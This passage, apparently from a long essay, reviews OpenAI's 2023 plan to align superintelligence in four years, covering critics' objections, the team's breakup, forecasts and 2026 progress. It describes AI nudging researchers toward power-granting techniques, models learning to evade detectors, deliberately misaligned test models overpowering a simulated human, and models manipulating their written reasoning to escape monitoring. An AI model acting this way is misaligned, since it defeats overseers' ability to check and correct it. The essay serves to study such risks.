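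Leike wrote that making a roughly human-level system "aligned enough" was much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point, but asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level "and no more", and said his view of the plan depended on the answer. thezvi had the same worry, arguing that the system would be useless if OpenAI undershot, and that if it overshot, nobody would be able to align the system or perhaps even notice the mistake.

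Leike replied that models were progressing through the range of human ability relatively slowly. He put GPT-4 at roughly the level of a well-read college undergraduate, better than some people and worse than others at many tasks. He thought researchers could forecast progress from how performance improves with scale, and he expected a period when models would be very useful for alignment research without being too dangerous to use.

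Such a window might be short, though. Leike told Filan that he thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely", and pointed to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo that had improved a lot from week to week. He argued that automated researchers could keep up because they could do thousands of years' worth of work each week. That helps only if they are already trustworthy when the takeoff begins.

AI could also advance smoothly through the human range of ability and still surprise people after that. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate between AI systems as a form of oversight, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans, which are all broadly similar, could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

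### Errors passed from one AI to the next

thezvi's comparison with a game of telephone assumed that each AI would align the next. Leike thought this misdescribed the plan. If people use one model's idea to train another, they are still the ones doing the aligning. For example, a model trained with RLHF might suggest a way to make RLHF produce fewer false statements. Researchers could then train the original model again with the improved method. Nothing would carry over from the first version to the second except the idea.

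This answer works well for accidental flaws, since a model that is slightly rude or overconfident can still have a sound idea. It works poorly for deception, because bad ideas can carry over too. Leike himself warned Wiblin that an AI could nudge researchers towards techniques that would give it, or later systems, more power. His compiler analogy has the same weakness, because someone who tampers with a compiler can make it add a hidden backdoor to every later compiler it builds. So the answer holds only if people can judge the ideas they receive, which is harder when AI does 99.9% of the work.

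Leike's comment also addressed thezvi's objection that developers who respond to what their detectors find will end up teaching models to evade the detectors. He thought this depended on how much developers used them. Researchers had spent years choosing image-recognition models by their scores on the same test set, which had distorted the results somewhat but had not made the test useless. If developers submit one model a week to the interpretability team for a pass-or-fail verdict, they learn at most one bit a week about how the team's tools work.

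Even one bit of feedback a week can be too much if developers keep trying. If they submit one model a week, every model is deceptive, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, one will more likely than not have passed by week 14. Leike wanted developers to find the cause of a failure before submitting another model, which avoids the problem as long as they have the patience to do it.

### Training misaligned models on purpose

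Some LessWrong commenters were alarmed that OpenAI planned to train misaligned models deliberately, and one doubted at first that the announcement said so. They worried that such a model might escape, and compared the idea to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

Christiano disagreed and wanted researchers to set up situations in which, for instance, a model obeys a simulated human during training and then overpowers that human as soon as it can. He thought that most experiments like this would add little or no risk, and that without them no institution could make a credible case that its alignment methods worked. He argued that rejecting them would require believing both that misalignment is unlikely to appear unless someone creates it and that a small amount of it in a laboratory could cause a global catastrophe. Another commenter rejected the comparison with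 viruses because a new virus probably won't exist unless a laboratory makes it, while AI companies were already building systems that might be misaligned.

Christiano's argument is convincing for models too weak to do much harm, especially with the harmless stand-in goals that Leike wanted to use. thezvi agreed that such tests were great for existing systems, but worried that nobody would know for sure when the models being tested had become dangerous. Leike replied only that the field would have to solve this soon anyway, and that every AI company would want its competitors to test for it.

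### No promise to stop

OpenAI had not promised to abandon capabilities research if it failed to solve alignment within four years. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wanted a binding commitment to do so, and wrote that without one, OpenAI's talk of safety was "just vacuous PR".

thezvi would have welcomed one but thought that the announcement already implied it. If a company has a team for aligning superintelligence and the team doesn't say it has succeeded, then presumably the company won't build superintelligence. He also saw a drawback in Miller's proposal. If OpenAI had to stop unless it succeeded, its staff would have a strong reason to convince themselves that they had. Miller's wording offered no protection against this, because he didn't say who would decide whether alignment was solved.

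Leike told Filan that if the team fell short, OpenAI would have to tell the public, and would then look for more time or a better approach. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer", but described the situation he most wanted to avoid, in which a company has a system that is probably aligned and some experts are still worried. Releasing it might bring in a billion dollars a week, so the pressure to release it grows with each week the company waits while the experts' tests remain inconclusive.

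Leike concluded that researchers must get much better at measuring alignment. His example is also a good argument for what Miller wanted, since the time to agree on a stopping rule is before money is at stake. Better measurements would help a company apply such a rule, but the company would still have to decide to adopt one.

Leike had a reason to doubt that stopping would work. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors might not. Even if the largest companies all agreed to stop, new ones would appear, and better chips would keep making it cheaper to train a powerful model. He didn't want to assume that anyone would solve this coordination problem, so he wanted to make as much progress on alignment as possible in the time available. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a pause, but not much of an argument against promising one on the condition that competitors do the same.

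In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models to strengthen its safeguards, as concern grew about AI agents going rogue, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development to shore up safety* (2026). Two weeks later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). OpenAI slowed down without a binding commitment, which is some evidence against Miller's charge that its talk of safety was empty. But it can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, which a binding commitment of the kind Miller wanted would prevent.

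### Can anyone "solve" alignment?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the goal itself. He wrote on Twitter that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, let alone in four years, and that engineers make them reliable by refining them continuously.

Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, strongly agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. She thought that continuing to avoid catastrophe as AI became more powerful would take continuous engineering and policy work. Even an AI that tried its best to do what its designers intended could cause a catastrophe if they or a thief used it to do harm. But she differed from LeCun on timing. She thought progress could be "scary fast" and people might not have time to take it step by step, so she was glad that some were planning ahead for AI systems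 that make all the decisions.

Engineers can refine jet engines because they survive the failures and learn from them. LeCun thought the same would be true of AI, and he didn't believe that AI posed a risk of extinction. thezvi accepted his points about the word "solve" and the deadline but thought it absurd to wait until a dangerous system existed to start refining it. If the first serious failure could leave nobody to learn from it, some of the work has to be done beforehand, even if "solve" is a poor word for that work.

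Leike partly agreed with LeCun. In reply to Leahy's criticism, he had written that alignment "is not binary", and he wanted the first automated researcher to be aligned only enough to be useful. But he still talks about solving alignment. Buteau notes in *Lessons from Jan Leike* that Leike titled a January 2026 essay "Alignment is not solved" and subtitled it "But it increasingly looks solvable".

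## What did the four-year goal commit OpenAI to, and where does it stand?

In footnote C of the announcement, Sutskever and Leike wrote that to solve the problem, OpenAI would also have to persuade machine learning and safety researchers that it had done so. OpenAI therefore couldn't meet the goal just by declaring success.

This standard is hard to meet, because that community included LeCun, who didn't think alignment was something anyone could solve, and Yudkowsky, who was pessimistic that anyone would. It is also vague, because Sutskever and Leike didn't say how many people had to agree. And a convinced community can still be wrong. But Leike had a good reason for wanting outside judges. He told Filan that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. He thought auditors should be independent of the company, so his own team was badly placed to do the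 job.

The announcement also caused some confusion about what OpenAI had to solve, because two of its sentences begin with "Our goal is". The first goal is to build the automated alignment researcher, and the second is to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. Leike told Filan that building the researcher was an "instrumental goal", a step towards working out how to align a system vastly smarter than people. One online commenter reported hearing from an OpenAI insider that the four-year goal was just to build the researcher, but Leike had co-written the goal and was speaking on the record, so his version is the better guide.

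### The schedule

Leike told Filan that four years was ambitious but felt achievable, and that a solution ready by 2027 would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. On Twitter he wrote that he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon". thezvi liked the attitude and didn't much mind if the work took six years, since it might have taken seven without the deadline.

Leike wanted the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make the automated researcher trustworthy enough to take over a lot of the work, so that most of what remained was engineering. He wanted the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence by mid-2027.

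Leike expected to fit a lot of work into the final year. If 99% of the work were automated, that year would produce as much as a century at the old pace, or about 17 years if people also had to check the results.

The plan depended on AI becoming capable enough to do alignment research. The team had repeatedly tried to use GPT-4 for this, and Leike said the model wasn't smart enough to help much. If its successors weren't either, the project would take longer, but superintelligence would also be further off, so the delay would matter less. If AI advanced faster than expected, superintelligence might arrive in under four years, and the team would have to change its plan.

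These conditions are reasonable, but they also give OpenAI an excuse for missing the date. They don't excuse a failure in which AI is capable enough but the alignment methods aren't ready, and Leike promised to tell the public if that happened. "We are accountable to that goal," he told Filan. OpenAI made a weaker commitment in footnote C, where it only hoped that its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately" if it lacked a very high level of confidence in its solutions.

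### How would anyone know?

When Yudkowsky asked how he would know if he was failing, Leike said the team would measure progress on parts of its research plan, such as scalable oversight, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. He didn't say what result would count as failure.

thezvi thought that judging superalignment by the alignment of current models would be "fatal". A method could work on GPT-5 and fail on a smarter model. It could also fail on GPT-5 only because GPT-5 wasn't smart enough for it. His example was Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. He expected it to work, if at all, only on models smart enough to follow the procedure but not smart enough to get around it.

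Leike replied that aligning GPT-5 wouldn't show that anyone could align a superintelligence. But he said methods meant for an automated researcher had to start working on some earlier system, and GPT-5 was a good candidate.

Results on the GPT-5 measure have since been good, but they settle little. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5, and that both companies' models had improved during 2025. He based this on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. In the same essay, he called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they can't, he expected, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that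 nobody can look at or fully trust.

### The forecasts

Leike told Filan that he put 85% on some version of the team's plan succeeding at aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He attached no deadline to this estimate. He cited RLHF working better than he had expected, and language models having already learned a great deal about what people value. In comments that thezvi quotes, Christiano objected that a similar list in one of Leike's essays counted successes Christiano would have strongly expected and left out things that hadn't worked well.

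In July 2023, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of success within four years at about 15%. This is compatible with Leike's figure of 85%. Someone who accepted both figures would think that the plan, if it ever works, has about an 18% chance of working on time (15 divided by 85).

The Manifold question depended on the team's own verdict, which is an easier test than footnote C. thezvi bet against success, partly because he trusted the team not to fool itself into announcing a solution it didn't have. He also thought a real 15% chance would be "amazingly great", provided the other 85% meant failing openly and learning from it.

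On the day of the announcement, NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked forecasters on Metaculus whether OpenAI would announce success by 30 June 2027. The forecast was already 1% in September 2025 and still 1% in June 2026, when Metaculus counted 218 forecasters. A solution from another company wouldn't count, but under the question's wording, an OpenAI announcement apparently would count even if it convinced nobody.

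Two other Manifold questions ended early, in May 2024, when OpenAI broke up the team. Under the rules of *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, the answer was no if the team dissolved before Yudkowsky thought it had succeeded. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* covered progress before 2027 and used an openly subjective standard. Neither result is evidence about OpenAI's work after that month.

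A smaller Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, is closer to Leike's promise to tell the public. Traders bet on whether, after 2027, the company or one of its senior leaders will admit to not having solved the problem. An optimistic admission counts, such as saying that OpenAI needs a few more years. In July 2025 traders put the chance of an admission at 23%, though forecasters on Metaculus were nearly certain that OpenAI wouldn't announce success on time.

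### What became of the team

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Sources told Fortune's Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team got far less than the promised 20%, and that its compute came from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

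One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute by May 2024 and still been on course to keep its promise. That would be a strange way to fund a plan whose first two years were for research, and one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

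Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, OpenAI's staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

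The end of the team didn't formally end the goal, because OpenAI had made the promise as a company and expected many of its teams to contribute. But OpenAI had created the separate team solely to align models much smarter than GPT-4, and Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by describing a different approach, with more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

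### The schedule in late 2026

OpenAI is still trying to build the automated researcher. In October 2025, Altman set two targets, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*: by September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a stronger AI researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the September target. Its "intern" can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

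OpenAI's new target of March 2028 is about 20 months after Leike wanted the automated researcher and eight months after the deadline for the entire goal. If OpenAI meets the new target and then needs the year Leike allowed for aligning superintelligence, it will finish in about March 2029.

The intern is also some way from doing 99% of the work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent time for every day of human work. Even if an agent got as much done in a day as a person, AI would be doing about 76% of the total. OpenAI found that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

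Leike, now at Anthropic, thinks that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that Claude wrote almost all of the team's research code and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to headcount, they thought the tools made their teams about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive, compared with the factor of at least ten that Leike hoped for in 2023.

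AI still lacks the judgment that alignment research needs. Leike wrote that his team had spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, meaning hard tasks with no clear right answer, but had made little progress and did not really know why. Alignment research is one of these tasks. He suggests getting around this by giving AI the parts of the research that people can measure, or by letting it try many things and filtering the results. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 worked this way, on failures that benchmarks can score.

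A commenter on Leike's essay replied that judgment isn't a separate part of the work. Even someone writing ordinary research code has to decide what to plot and which odd result to mention. Human science survives bad judgment because different groups make different mistakes and catch one another's, but copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five if they share a blind spot. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on millions of copies of the same researcher, and having people replicate a sample of the results would only partly answer it.

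Leike has also narrowed the job since 2023. He now writes that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly", and that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. This is close to the OpenAI insider's version of the goal, which OpenAI hasn't met either.

Leike allowed for the excuse that AI advanced too slowly, saying that if no model was good enough to do the research, the problem wouldn't be so urgent. OpenAI would find that hard to argue given what its own chief scientist has written. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He called this problem by far the most urgent one OpenAI has.

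Both assumptions that Sutskever and Leike flagged in footnote B now look weaker. They had worried that models might stop generalizing well outside their training. Pachocki described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but acted against the values they had learned in other ways. Sutskever and Leike had also worried that models might learn to undermine supervision. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write down before acting. Pachocki wrote that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down.

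Pachocki's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which sounds like the 2023 plan, except that Leike's team left it to others to make AI good at research. OpenAI now wants one system to advance both alignment and AI itself, because Pachocki thinks the company can't stay at the frontier any other way. Leahy and Shear had described the 2023 plan in roughly those terms. Leike replied to such criticism that his team wasn't trying to improve AI's research abilities, but that reply doesn't apply to the new plan.

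The community that footnote C refers to isn't convinced. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, similarly distinguishes today's models, which its author considers pretty well aligned, from the problem as a whole. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* found some experts increasingly relaxed, while AI professor Stuart Russell thought aligned AI was possible but wouldn't happen without regulation.

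Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. He has become more worried since 2023, when he found it very plausible that AI could do huge amounts of research before takeover became a significant risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he warned against treating these numbers as precise. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

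In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while keeping that AI aligned. This is close to what Leike had promised OpenAI would say, but the company didn't mention the four-year goal, which then had ten months left.

### "This decade"

In 2023 Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive this decade. Their view that it could arrive this decade has held up better than their sense that it was far off. Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue until AI is improving itself. Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research in several months to several years. If it then speeds up its own development, he thinks the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the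 transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

If OpenAI's automated researcher arrives in March 2028 and can do all of that work, and Christiano is right about the six months, superintelligence would arrive in September 2028, halfway through the year that Leike had set aside for learning how to align it. Even if OpenAI missed its target by more than a year, superintelligence could still arrive before 2030. This assumes that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of compute, and that nobody slows down on purpose. Christiano calls the evidence on the first assumption very uncertain.
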